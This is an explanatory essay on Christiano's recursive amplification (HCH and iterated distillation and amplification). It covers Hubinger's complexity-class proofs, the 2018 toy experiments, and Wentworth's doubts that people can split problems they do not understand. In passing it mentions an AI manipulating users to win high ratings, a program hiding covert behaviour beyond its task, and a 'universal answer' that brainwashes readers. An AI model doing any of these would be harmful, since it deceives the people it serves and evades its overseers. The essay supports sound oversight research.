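# Why a faithfully simulated human still fails on complex tasks in recursive amplification

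## What recursive amplification asks of a person

Recursive amplification is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions too hard for any one person to answer or mark. In its idealised form, a person given such a question can consult copies of themselves, and those copies can consult further copies, forming a tree. Answers pass back up the tree until the first person can reply. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea in posts and papers from 2016 onwards. Some critics doubt that any AI could imitate a person well enough to fill the tree. Even if one could, and the person were competent and well-meaning, the tree might still give bad answers to complex questions because of what that person cannot do.

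### The missing training signal

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the system did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car drives well. But no single person can design a city's transit system, or understand enough of a finished design to evaluate it reliably. Waiting to see how the transit system turns out would give an accurate signal, but in the paper's example that takes ten years. The usual alternative is to train on something measurable that tends to go along with the real goal, such as how satisfied users say they are. An AI system that optimizes that measure hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

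Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) describes the difficulty as a trade-off. A system that learns from results in the world can discover strategies no human has thought of, but it optimises a stand-in for what people want. A system that copies human judgements mostly stays within the range of known human behaviour, which also limits its ability. Christiano's scheme tries to raise that limit while still copying human judgements.

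### Hugh and his copies

The idealised tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016, reposted 2018), Paul Christiano imagines a person called Hugh with a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. The definition is deliberately recursive, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

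In a comment under the post, Rafael Harth points out that the definition covers a family of schemes that differ in which human is simulated and how long each copy may think. He adds that a copy's clock has to stop while the copies below it work, so its time budget (an hour, say, or a day) covers only its own reading, thinking and writing.

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, and the copies pass the question on endlessly without doing any work. Vaniver replied that this strategy does fail, and described one that looks as if it will terminate, in which Hugh answers the questions he can and breaks the rest into smaller ones.

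Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it directly, but he sees that he could with lemmas A, B and C, so he asks the machine for each one separately. The copy of Hugh who receives A cannot prove it either, and asks for three smaller lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa finds a proof and writes it down. That proof goes back to the copy working on A, who by now also has a proof, a disproof or an "I couldn't make progress" for Ab and Ac. This copy either writes up a conclusion about A or tries different sub-lemmas. Once A, B and C have come back, Hugh assembles the proof of the conjecture.

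This is wasteful, since copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it. Hugh also has to supply all the mathematical judgement. He has to guess that A, B and C would be enough, a copy has to recognise that it can prove Aa, and every copy on the way up has to tell whether a proof is sound.

Even the definition of HCH depends on Hugh's discipline. The commenter cousin_it observed that a self-referring definition may have many solutions, some of them weird. For instance, HCH could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano conceded that HCH is not unique when the chain of subquestions never ends, and that ruling out a bad solution then takes work. Hugh avoids this problem only if he keeps making his questions smaller.

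### From the tree to a trained model

Nobody can run an endless tree of people. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a training procedure that tries to approximate one. Cotra explains it with a personal assistant. A human overseer, H, first trains a model to imitate H at the job. The model is no better than H, but it is faster, and H can run many copies of it at once. So H delegates: one copy finds a time for the client's recurring team meeting, another works out what to order for lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. This is the amplification step. H with helpers decides better than H alone but costs far more to run, so the distillation step trains a new model to produce the same decisions directly. H then begins again with the new model as the helper. Stuart Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), writes the recursion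 as follows, where A[n] is the model after n rounds:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The same H appears in every round, and only the helpers improve. A reader of Cotra's post calculated that if the starting model is useless and H always has two helpers, then after n rounds the model is imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans.

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) generalizes that observation. Amplifying a policy that does nothing produces a computation that calls only H. Amplifying again produces a computation that calls H and the previous computation, so it still reduces to calls to H. Under some simple mathematical conditions, the sequence converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH. It follows that if nobody can find a way for a crowd of H's to do a task together, no amplification procedure will produce a policy that can do it, however many rounds it runs.

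Christiano and colleagues built a small working version. The system learned five toy algorithmic tasks, with H supplying the splits and a model learning to give the answers. In one task, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must report where an item ends up after, say, 32 shuffles. To split that question, H asks where the item lands after 16 shuffles, and then where an item starting from that place lands after 16 more. On all five tasks, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. The result is good evidence that a model can learn from correct splits. But H was a hard-coded program, not a human, and Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments provide no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

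### What a faithful copy secures

A faithful simulation gives, on every input, the answer the real person would give in the same circumstances. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), explains why this would be worth having. He argues that ordinary training can get a system to do X much more easily than to do X and nothing else. In his example, a tester can run a program to confirm that it solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to confirm that the program does not also modulate the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Nobody can write a simple score for the absence of every such extra behavior.

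Yudkowsky criticises most of the scheme but grants that exact imitation would avoid this trouble completely, because an exact imitation of a human "possesses exactly the same alignment properties as the human". A system that learns to maximise a human's approval, by contrast, may find ways of earning approval that the human would hate. Yudkowsky considers Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman reasonably aligned, and says he would more or less accept someone handing them the keys to the universe, since he expects they would later hand the keys back.

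That concession covers one copy at a time. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that a system of well-meaning parts can still behave badly as a whole, and that ruling this out requires a further premise. Armstrong objects that even a single agent is aligned only under certain conditions. A spam filter is harmless as long as it can only filter messages, and people act against their own interests in many circumstances. If someone can be trusted with a calendar, a faithful copy will be as trustworthy with a government as that person would be, but we may not know how trustworthy that is.

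An exact copy also has the person's limits. If Hugh cannot follow an argument in the time allowed, a copy with the same page and the same time cannot follow it either, and any wording that misleads Hugh also misleads the copy. A tree of Hughs has more hours in total than one Hugh, and its members pass notes to each other. Anything the tree can do that Hugh cannot must come from the extra hours and the notes.

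### The assumption of arbitrarily high capability

Cotra writes that one property IDA seems to need is that at least some human experts can reach arbitrarily high capability at the task by applying amplification repeatedly. She divides this into two claims. The first is that there is some threshold of general ability above which a person, given unlimited time and memory and assistants of similar intelligence, can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. The second is that at least some human experts are above that threshold. The first claim is partly about how far an ideal tree could reach, but the second is about actual people.

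OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the public announcement of the method, makes the demands on a person sound modest. Given a piece of a task, the person must be able to identify clear smaller components of it, and must be able to do very small instances. For example, someone defending a collection of servers and routers can ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. At the lowest level, a person decides whether a particular line in a log file is suspicious. That decision is easy enough, but the question about interactions looks much less like a smaller component, because answering it requires some grasp of both kinds of attack.

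Christiano and colleagues ask for still less in any single round. Ten agents working together need only do 10 per cent better than one agent alone for the next model to have something to learn from. Human organisations achieve this in many fields despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies would not have. Copies can also work one after another, so the task need not be one that people can do in parallel.

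This is a reasonable argument for expecting the first rounds to help, but it does not establish that capability can become arbitrarily high, because successive gains can shrink towards a ceiling. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a Go-playing network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. One can train a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach, run that one for longer, and repeat. If the original network's play stops improving, so does the whole procedure, since it has no outside measure of whether it is winning. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program to which Cotra compares IDA, does not have this problem because the rules of Go determine who won, whereas HCH has only Hugh's opinion of the answers.

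Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long, but he believes that humans will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions people face, even if each has only a short time. He described the wider disagreement as being about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and hoped to settle it by finding simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

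Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes that Christiano could turn out to be wrong if hard problems need intuitive flashes of insight that trees of humans cannot reproduce. He adds that the assumption that such trees can solve these problems need not hold for an arbitrary untrained person, only for the sort of person whose behaviour the model would really learn from. A failure by novices is therefore weaker evidence against it than a failure by practised people. Caution matters as well as ability. Christiano noted that a more guarded human makes for a less capable system, though one more likely to reflect that human's interests, and he left open whether a prudent person could have both.

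### Telling the person's failure from the model's

When a trained system gives a bad answer, the fault may lie with the imitation or with the person it imitates. Christiano's definitions separate the two. If a real prediction algorithm P replaces the perfect machine, the result, which he calls HCHᴾ, can be no more capable than P. HCH itself has no such predictor, so any limit on its capability comes from Hugh and from how the Hughs work together. Hubinger similarly separates the question of whether imitation training would arrive at HCH, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, from the question of whether HCH could solve hard problems. In principle, one could find out which fault was responsible by putting the real person at every place in the tree and seeing whether the answer improved, which would mean the imitation had been at fault. Better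 machine learning would not have helped if the answer stayed bad.

Many of Yudkowsky's objections concern the imitation. He thinks copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A Go program whose play a scholar could not distinguish from that of the old master Shusaku would be harder to build than one that beat him, and a human, though much smarter than a pocket calculator, cannot imitate one without paper and pencil. He thinks a machine that could imitate people exactly would already be a superintelligence, with all the dangers of one. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said his approach does not depend on it. Assuming faithful simulation therefore gives the scheme more than either man expects it to have, and better imitation cannot fix any failure that remains.

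Faithfulness is also hard to check, because nobody ever asks the real person nearly all of the questions in the tree. In another version of *Humans Consulting HCH*, the machine imitates "what the human would do if asked that question", but the real Hugh receives the conjecture and never sees lemma Aa. The training loop of Christiano and colleagues has the same gap. A second model learns to predict H's decisions and generates the training data, so H personally handles only a sample of the questions. An experimenter can put a few more to the real person, but in the arrangement Yudkowsky discusses, each test takes a day of that person's thinking. For the rest, calling a copy faithful is a claim about what Hugh would write if he had only a note about lemma Aa to work from and had to stop by evening.

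## How far the tree reaches if the person never fails

Suppose Hugh never makes a mistake. He splits every question well, does his own piece correctly, and recognises a good answer from a copy. The tree would still have limits, because it contains a finite number of copies and each has limited time. A tree of real Hughs cannot do better than this perfect tree, so working out what the perfect tree could do gives an upper limit for the real one.

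### Measuring a task

Whether a task fits a given tree depends on its total labour, its depth and its largest piece. Total labour is the combined working time of all the copies. Depth is the number of levels of splitting needed before each part of the question is small enough to answer directly. The largest piece is the longest stretch of thinking that one copy must do alone because nobody can divide it further.

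Ought, a research non-profit that studied how to divide up thinking, gives a multiplication example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* that is small on all of these measures. A worker has 15 minutes to find 351 × 5,019. She asks one copy of herself for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, then asks a third to add those results and one more 5,019. If none of the copies delegates further, the job takes four people and two levels, and no piece takes more than a few minutes. Ought expresses total labour as a budget of calls to the worker. Anyone who asks a subquestion decides how much of her remaining budget the copy answering it may use. HCH is the limiting case where the budget is unbounded.

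More copies can supply more labour and more levels, but they don't make the largest piece smaller. If one step in a proof takes a week of continuous thought and each copy has a day, a million extra copies will not help. The size of that piece also depends on the person, because someone who knows the subject may see how to divide a step that looks indivisible to Hugh. Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about how far people can decompose cognitive work is largely about how big the largest piece is for the questions that matter.

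### Ten levels, ten questions, one day

In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked what the hardest problem is that a ten-level tree could solve if each person could think for one day and ask the next level ten questions.

The number of copies is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111.

At a day each, the 1,111,111,111 copies do about three million person-years of work, counting 365 working days a year. A billion of them, nine-tenths of the total, are at the bottom level, where they must answer without asking anyone else. At the top, Hugh sees only ten replies and has one day to read them, think about them and write his answer.

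Christiano replied that it depends on the human. He guessed that this tree could do something like "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies can use pointers, which let them refer to material without reading it, but he said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it answered that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe the typical days of people at different levels of the tree. The thread ends without that description.

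The tree certainly has enough labour. If Christiano meant rediscovering the theory, one can compare the tree with history. Leibniz published his calculus in 1684 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. Three million person-years would keep about 13,000 people at work throughout that period, which is probably more than the number who contributed. But those people could spend years learning what their predecessors knew, while each copy has only a day. Cousin_it's objection is about the largest single piece of work. If some step towards general relativity needs a person who is fluent in calculus, and nobody becomes fluent in a day, the other billion copies can't help with that step. Christiano's guess can be right only if the copies can divide the understanding itself, so that each contributes to the theory while grasping little of it.

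The choice of one day matters for the same reason. Ought gives its workers 15 minutes. Ten levels of such workers would have about 32,000 years of thinking time in total, and two more levels would multiply that by a hundred, bringing it back above three million years. Adding levels easily restores the total time, but every piece of the task must now fit into 15 minutes.

Christiano conceded to Yudkowsky that amplification works no better than one person thinking for arbitrarily long. A Hugh who lived for three million years with unlimited paper could take the part of each copy in turn, answering its question and filing the answer, so he could produce anything the tree can. He could also spend his first year learning calculus and use it from then on, which the tree cannot do. The tree matches him only if whatever he would have learned in that year can go into notes that a newcomer can read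 and use within a day.

### What flawless copies could compute

Computer scientists describe a scheme's ceiling more formally by asking which class of problems it could solve if everyone in it performed perfectly. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) does this for several proposals, including HCH. It replaces the person with an algorithm, H, that reliably solves any problem in P and nothing harder. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

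H may also put questions to the trained model. Hubinger assumes training has succeeded completely, so the model gives exactly the answer H would give with the model's help. This amounts to assuming a faithful simulation. By his definition, the scheme reaches a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy that makes the model's answers always correct. H does not have to be able to check those answers.

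Hubinger first proved that HCH reaches at least PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve using polynomial memory, however long it takes. In the proof, the copies simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes one symbol at a time on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. The first copy writes down the machine's starting position and passes it on. Each later copy looks up the rule that applies, changes one symbol, and passes the new tape to another copy. When the machine stops, the copy that ran the last step reports yes or no, and the copies above pass that answer back up. Since the program uses only polynomial memory, the tape is short enough for each copy to write out in polynomial time.

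This is more a chain than a tree because each copy asks only one question, so ten levels would carry the machine through only nine steps. Hugh could get much further by asking one copy for the tape after the first tenth of the machine's run, giving that tape to another copy for the next tenth, and so on. If every copy below him does the same, ten levels are enough for a billion steps, one for each copy at the bottom, and the limit is then total labour.

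In a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger extended the result to EXP, the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time, meaning the number of steps can be as large as 2 raised to some polynomial in the length of the question. A machine that runs that long may fill more tape than any copy has time to read, so the copies ask about single squares of the tape instead of passing tapes around.

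To find the machine's state after step 500, for instance, a copy asks three questions about step 499: what the machine's state was and which symbol it was reading, which symbol was immediately to the left, and which was immediately to the right. The copy then applies the rule and answers. Each question leads to others about step 498, and so on back to the start, where the answer is part of the original question. The top copy asks for the machine's state at a step by which the machine must have stopped. The questions stay short because even large numbers take few digits to write, with only 13 needed for step one trillion.

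The theorem does not limit how many copies the method uses. The same questions recur in different branches, as the lemmas did in Vaniver's example, and each extra step can multiply the number of copies by nearly two and a half. Following the machine for 23 steps can take 1.3 billion copies, more than the whole tree in cousin_it's example. The theorem therefore shows that the method can solve any problem in EXP in principle, but it does not provide a practical way to do so.

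Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so HCH may reach further than he proved. He said he was reasonably confident in the original proofs, though he was not a complexity theorist.

### Pointers and strong HCH

The PSPACE and EXP results are about weak HCH, in which copies exchange only ordinary text, short enough to write and read in the time allowed. Ought points out that this restriction would prevent the tree from sorting a list of a million items, because nobody could pass the list to the first worker.

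A pointer solves that problem. It is a label that stands for some data, and a copy can open it or pass it on unopened. Hugh can ask one copy to sort the first half of the list, another to sort the second half and a third to merge the results, without reading any of the items himself. He can also read a book through pointers, where each one opens to show a sentence or two and another pointer to the text that follows.

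Strong HCH is the version that allows pointers. In Ought's account, pointers can refer to other copies as well as to data, so Hugh can return to a copy he has already consulted. Ought's example is a worker who asks for the size of an American football field and then asks the same copy, "What about a soccer field?" The follow-up makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier question. A simulated person can remember it if the copy's state is saved and later resumed. This is impossible with real people, so Ought suggests giving the follow-up to a different worker along with a written record of the conversation. The new worker still lacks whatever the original worker had in mind but did not write down.

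Hubinger showed that HCH with pointers reaches R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that a program can settle in finite time. The copies again act out a Turing machine, but each sees only the symbol the machine is reading and two pointers, one to the tape on the left and one to the tape on the right. Each step therefore takes the same small amount of work, however long the tape grows. Ought argues informally for a similar conclusion, that a scheme with pointers and either recursion or a long enough sequence of workers can carry out any computation.

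The ceiling could hardly be higher, but pointers do not give a copy more time to understand what it opens. A copy that opens a pointer to a page of general relativity still has only a day to make sense of it.

### What the proofs take for granted

All these proofs assume a person who carries out every polynomial-time step without error. This is an odd way to describe a person, because polynomial time concerns how fast the work grows as questions get longer, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. A commenter under Hubinger's first post pointed out that people can solve a notoriously hard kind of logic puzzle if it has fewer than ten clauses, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. The commenter still thought the results useful, and compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm would find the best policy given unlimited data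 and computing power. Such proofs never apply exactly, but they give some reason to trust the algorithm.

The proofs also assume that someone has already found the method. Hubinger's definition requires only that a suitable strategy exists, and each of his proofs starts with a Turing machine that solves the problem and has the copies carry out its steps. This is realistic for some questions. A programmer could write a procedure that settles who wins from any chess position, though it would take far too long to run, and a tree of clerks could follow it. But nobody has a procedure for deciding which of two transit systems a city should build, and clerks who add no judgement of their own to the rules they follow couldn't make that decision without one.

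So if the number of copies is unlimited, a critic who thinks HCH would fail at hard problems has to argue that Hugh would not find a good way to use the tree's computing power, or would not manage to carry it out, rather than that the tree has too little power. The theorems don't answer this criticism, because Hubinger assumed both abilities at the start.

### The 2018 experiments

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained their model on five algorithmic tasks. These came close to this ideal case because a hard-coded program took Hugh's place. The shuffling task used the same kind of shortcut as the chain of tapes above.

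In another task, the model gets a table that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. It has to add up the values of all the strings that match a pattern, such as 0 in the first place, 1 in the fourth and the rest blank. The program splits the question by filling the first blank with 0 in one subquestion and 1 in the other, then adds the two answers. When all six places are blank, the full tree takes six rounds of splitting and has 64 look-ups at the bottom and 63 additions above them. The largest single step is adding two small numbers.

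The remaining tasks were to find the value of a variable from a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another, the label of the group containing a given point, and the length of the shortest route between two points in a network. The program had to step in 6,000 times for the definitions, 7,000 for the shuffles, 10,000 for the patterns, 20,000 for the labels and 24,000 for the routes.

The label and route tasks needed more complex splits than the other three. To find the first stop on a route from x to y, for instance, the program asks the model that same question, gets a second suggestion by asking again or picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps the better of the two. In an ideal tree this would never end, because each copy passes on the question it received, as Kennaway pointed out. It works in training because the question goes to the current version of the model, whose answers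 are random at first and improve a little each time it learns from the comparison.

Christiano and colleagues made the conditions favourable in other ways too. When the program looked up a basic fact, such as whether a link joined two points, it received the correct answer immediately. Training began with small instances and moved to larger ones once the model could predict at least 85 per cent of its training answers. The ordinary training they used for comparison also needed small instances first. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training, because the system had to produce its own training answers.

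The finished model could see the whole table or network at once, while the program never did, and Christiano and colleagues note that the model may have learned to solve the tasks in a completely different way. They also say that running the splits directly, as a tree, would have been inefficient for all five tasks. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of how well a tree of copies would perform.

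It also left Hugh's part untested. The program could not get tired, misread a question or lose track of the task. It also never had to work out how to split a task, because Christiano and colleagues already understood the tasks, knew a method for each, and had done the splitting in advance. With a transit system, Hugh would have to work out the split himself, for a problem that no one fully understands.

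## Splitting a problem the person does not understand

Suppose a city has to choose between two transit systems and asks Hugh, who has never planned one. He asks his copies which system costs less, which would carry more of today's passengers, and which the city could finish sooner. They answer all three questions correctly, and Hugh recommends the cheaper system based on their answers. But new lines change where people live, and in this city the more expensive system would have attracted enough housing along its route to carry far more people within 15 years. Hugh's recommendation is wrong because he did not ask about housing.

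Extra copies don't help much here. A copy with the passenger question can count today's passengers more carefully, or ask further copies to count them district by district. It might notice that Hugh had left out housing if he explained what the number was for, but if it received only the request for a count, it would have no reason to think about housing. Copies lower down can also make bad splits, but those may spoil only one branch, while a bad split at the top affects the whole answer.

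This does less harm when Hugh can see that something is missing. With Vaniver's mathematical conjecture, Hugh gets stuck writing the proof if his lemmas are not enough, and he can ask for another. He gets no such warning with the answers about cost, passengers and speed, because he can turn them into a recommendation even if his list was incomplete.

### Finding parts that can stand alone

Even a complete list of subquestions may be a bad split. Splitting saves effort when the parts depend little on each other. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* describes this gain in terms of degrees of freedom, the separate choices needed to reach a solution. When two parts are independent, their degrees of freedom add instead of multiplying.

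A design with 20 yes-or-no choices has 1,048,576 possible versions. If the choices fall into two groups of ten that do not affect each other, two copies can search 1,024 combinations each, or 2,048 in total. If instead ten of the choices affect both halves and each half has only five of its own, each copy must search its five again for every setting of the shared ten, which makes 65,536 combinations in total. Hugh also has to know which choices are shared before he can divide the work this way.

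John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher and a critic of the scheme, argues that someone can divide a problem into goals that are all necessary and leave nothing out, and still split it badly, because each goal involves most of the system. He would like each subproblem to involve only a few components, ideally one. If Hugh had to design a bridge, he could ask one copy to make it strong and another to make it cheap, but both copies would want to change the same beams. He would do better to give one copy the deck and the other the foundations, because they would need to agree only about where the two meet. Engineers know this from building bridges, but someone who had never seen a bridge might well start by splitting the problem into strength and cost.

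### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth's case against the scheme starts from his experience of working in and around growing organisations. He thinks people are bad at finding clean ways to divide a problem that nobody has divided before. He grants that good splits exist, such as production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable goods, but people mostly reuse these. He thinks anyone who could reliably invent new ones would make a great deal of money.

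He then asks who could repair a bad split at the top. If Hugh's subquestions fail to convey what he wants, only Hugh could notice, because the copies below have nothing else to check them against. Even the original question, as Hugh words it in English, only approximates something less definite in his head. Wentworth says that in software companies, a manager can explain a whole problem in reasonable detail, without splitting it, and the developers may still build the wrong thing.

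Hugh could ask some copies to work out which subquestions to ask. Wentworth replies that those copies would need to know what to ask to find that out, and so would the copies they consulted. He does not see where the missing knowledge would enter. Watching the tree at work would not reveal the gap either, because a list that omits something important looks complete to anyone who does not know what is missing.

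This part of the argument seems too strong. People discover questions they had missed, often while working on related ones. A copy that spends its day reading about transit in other cities may well come across the effect on housing, even though it started out knowing no more than Hugh. Wentworth notes that the same argument applies to one person's private reasoning, where there is no better judge. He shows that the tree cannot guarantee a complete list of questions, but not that it will never find one.

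Finally, Wentworth argues that examples of problems people have split successfully, however many there are, don't show that a tree could be relied on to solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment breaks into a great many subproblems, and most of those break up again. If the people in the tree cannot split even one of them without losing a crucial consideration, that failure can ruin the result.

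How damaging this is depends on what the tree is used for. A tree that could handle only network security would still be useful, and Hugh can sometimes work around a subproblem that can't be split, as a mathematician works around a lemma they can't prove. The claim is much more serious for anyone who needs the arbitrarily high capability that Cotra described, because they can't limit themselves to questions that suit the method.

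Wentworth's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He expects a business owner with legal training to write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because the lawyer does not know exactly what the owner wants and the owner does not know what the law allows. He says he has seen the same thing with product designers who can also code. He also cites a relay trial in which programmers passed a problem along every few minutes, though that trial tested short time limits as much as splitting. He presented the argument as deliberately one-sided and said that his considered opinions were usually kinder.

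### What companies can show

One objection is that organisations routinely split problems and achieve things no individual could. One reader said that the value of companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, at sale or stock-market listing rises roughly in line with their number of employees, and that nearly all of those worth $100 million or more have over 100 employees. Wentworth answered that success tends to cause hiring, and that Instagram had, as he recalled, 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion.

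He also pointed out that a hundred people working for a month put in a hundred times as many hours as one person. HCH requires a group to succeed without anyone doing a very large chunk of the work, which is harder. A company can do well because a few people understand nearly everything, but no copy in the tree has time to learn that much.

Based on a handful of mostly programming projects with up to 100 people, another reader guessed that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people achieve ten times as much as one. This is a rough personal estimate, but it fits the common view that each extra person helps, though a little less than the one before. It also supports Christiano's modest claim that a group of ten can beat one person by 10 per cent. It does not show that people can split any problem they meet, because companies choose their work, and a company that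 hires hundreds of people has presumably found something it can divide among them.

Copies of Hugh also share the same goals, unlike the people in real organisations. Economic models of firms and markets generally attribute inefficiency to people having different interests. One sceptic of HCH, who nonetheless thought Wentworth overconfident, argued that most of that inefficiency would disappear from the models if everyone wanted the same thing. Real organisations also have to limit their staff, whereas an ideal tree has unlimited free labour. The sceptic asked why shared goals and free labour together would still not be enough.

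Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and were not competing for credit, and they still had coordination problems. He thought these groups lacked information. A participant in the discussion supported him with an example from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then replaced the rules with a charge of $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid, and most of the negotiation stopped. The price let everyone see quickly how much a risk mattered to the others, which had been hard to work out even though nobody was cheating.

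Labour in the tree is free, so the copies can negotiate for hours. That gives the sceptic a good answer to objections about office politics, staff costs and slow meetings, but it doesn't help Hugh with the transit system. The copies who studied cost, passengers and speed had no conflicting interests, and none of them was hiding anything about housing.

Some work also has to be done in order, which limits how much a real organisation can speed it up by hiring. *A note about differential technological development* predicts that AI alignment will need a lot of this serial work, as well as work that many people can do at once. It also predicts that there will be at most a handful of years for the serial work after the first rudimentary general AI appears. In the ideal tree, copies can work one after another, so the order is no obstacle, but somebody still has to decide what the steps are.

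### Planning the splits in advance

Hugh could work from a plan made in advance instead of making up his subquestions on the spot. William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is misleading to picture HCH as a crowd of workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In that picture, a worker called Bob reads a question, thinks briefly and writes whatever subquestions occur to him. Saunders describes two alternatives in which a research team led by Alice has planned the work beforehand.

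In one version, Alice's team writes down 100 million possible questions, the subquestions to ask for each, and simple computer code for combining the answers. The "human" in HCH is then a program that looks up questions in this table. A full table would be too big to write, so in the other version the team writes a manual on how to split questions, and Bob studies it. The team also runs many experiments to learn what people like Bob do with the manual. Saunders compares Bob to a translator who can turn any ten-word English sentence into German, although nobody could list all such sentences with their translations.

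A manual could help Hugh a lot. It might tell him to ask how each option would change the demand for travel, and to read how similar decisions turned out elsewhere. Either instruction could lead him to consider housing. The manual can also define terms so that copies understand a question the same way. Alice's team has to write it only once, and every copy of a person who has studied it already knows it, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted that this last advantage is real, but added that if the scheme depends on it, its proponents should make it central and test it on people now.

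So Saunders's point answers the objection that copies must improvise, but he offered it mainly as a reason to think HCH could be safe. As a source of ability, it can add only what Alice's team knows or can discover. A commenter objected that planning everything in advance again requires researchers to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before anyone runs the system, a burden that amplification had seemed to remove. Saunders partly agreed. Bob can still catch a typing error that would defeat the table, but the designers need procedures that can correct any way the reasoning might go wrong. Transit planners could write a useful chapter for Hugh, but nobody could write one for a problem that no one yet understands.

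Another defender of HCH would have Hugh pass the top-level question unchanged to many teams of copies instead of splitting it. The teams would try different approaches and criticise each other's work, much as a scientific community does. More than 99 per cent of the work in the tree could go to such checks, and a hand-picked group of people with good tools could replace Hugh.

Using several teams addresses the objection that one person's split is a single point of failure, because one team may think of an approach that another overlooks. The defender was not sure that HCH could solve every kind of problem, but expected a cautious group to admit when it was stuck instead of giving a wrong answer. Wentworth thinks that a group needs the missing knowledge to recognise that it is missing. Much of their disagreement was about whether a well-chosen group, given a couple of weeks and its own tree,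 would work out which safeguards it needed. The defender was fairly confident that it would, but conceded that we can't be more certain than that about any scheme that relies on humans.

### When crowd workers do the splitting

Crowdsourcing researchers have put ordinary people in Hugh's position. In most crowdsourcing, the person who wants the work divides it into small tasks and pays strangers online to do them. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012), in *Collaboratively crowdsourcing workflows with turkomatic*, had the workers plan the work as well. A worker who received a job through their tool, Turkomatic, could do it or divide it into smaller jobs for other workers. This is close to HCH with strangers in place of copies of Hugh.

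In two evaluations, workers who planned without supervision were only partly successful. Results improved substantially when the requester watched the planning and stepped in to change tasks or solutions. The requester knew the job's purpose and could recognise a split that would not serve it. In HCH, nobody outside the tree has that role. Hugh would have to correct the plan himself, and he can't if he understands the problem no better than the copies do.

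A fixed plan can also fail because the workers learn something after they start. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, followed 22 workers in six online teams, each with a complex web development project and a workflow that laid out who would do what. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but they often prevented workers from adapting the plan as they worked. Retelny and colleagues suggest that complex work may be a fundamental limitation of crowdsourcing by workflow. Six teams doing one kind of project is thin evidence for such a general conclusion, but the difficulty does not depend on the workers being lazy or dishonest.

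HCH is more flexible than those workflows. Hugh can read the first answers and ask different questions, and a copy can write back that its question was the wrong one. Room to revise also helped workers on Mechanical Turk. Those who alternated between choosing a goal for a whole short story and turning that goal into small tasks produced better stories than those who followed a standard step-by-step workflow. But each revision takes some of Hugh's limited time, and he will revise only if the answers give him a reason to.

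Most differences between paid crowd workers and copies of one expert favour the copies. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) cites earlier research in which roughly 30 per cent of crowd workers' output was of low quality. Small changes in the instructions also affected how workers responded, and requesters had few ways to communicate with them. Copies of a careful expert would produce less careless work. They would also know each other's habits, which seems to matter a great deal. In one field experiment, crowd teams whose members were familiar with each other did twice as well on a shared task as teams of strangers.

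However, an online team of strangers can combine different knowledge, such as a programmer's and a graphic designer's, while a tree of Hughs has only what Hugh knows and can look up. So these trials give little reason to expect copies of an expert to fail at work the expert understands. They are more informative about work outside the expert's field, where careful people can also split a problem into the wrong parts.

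### Training a model to split

If Hugh cannot find a good split, a trained model might. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose to train one in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, because they think human splitting is hard to scale to complex tasks. Their paper is a roadmap and contains no experiments.

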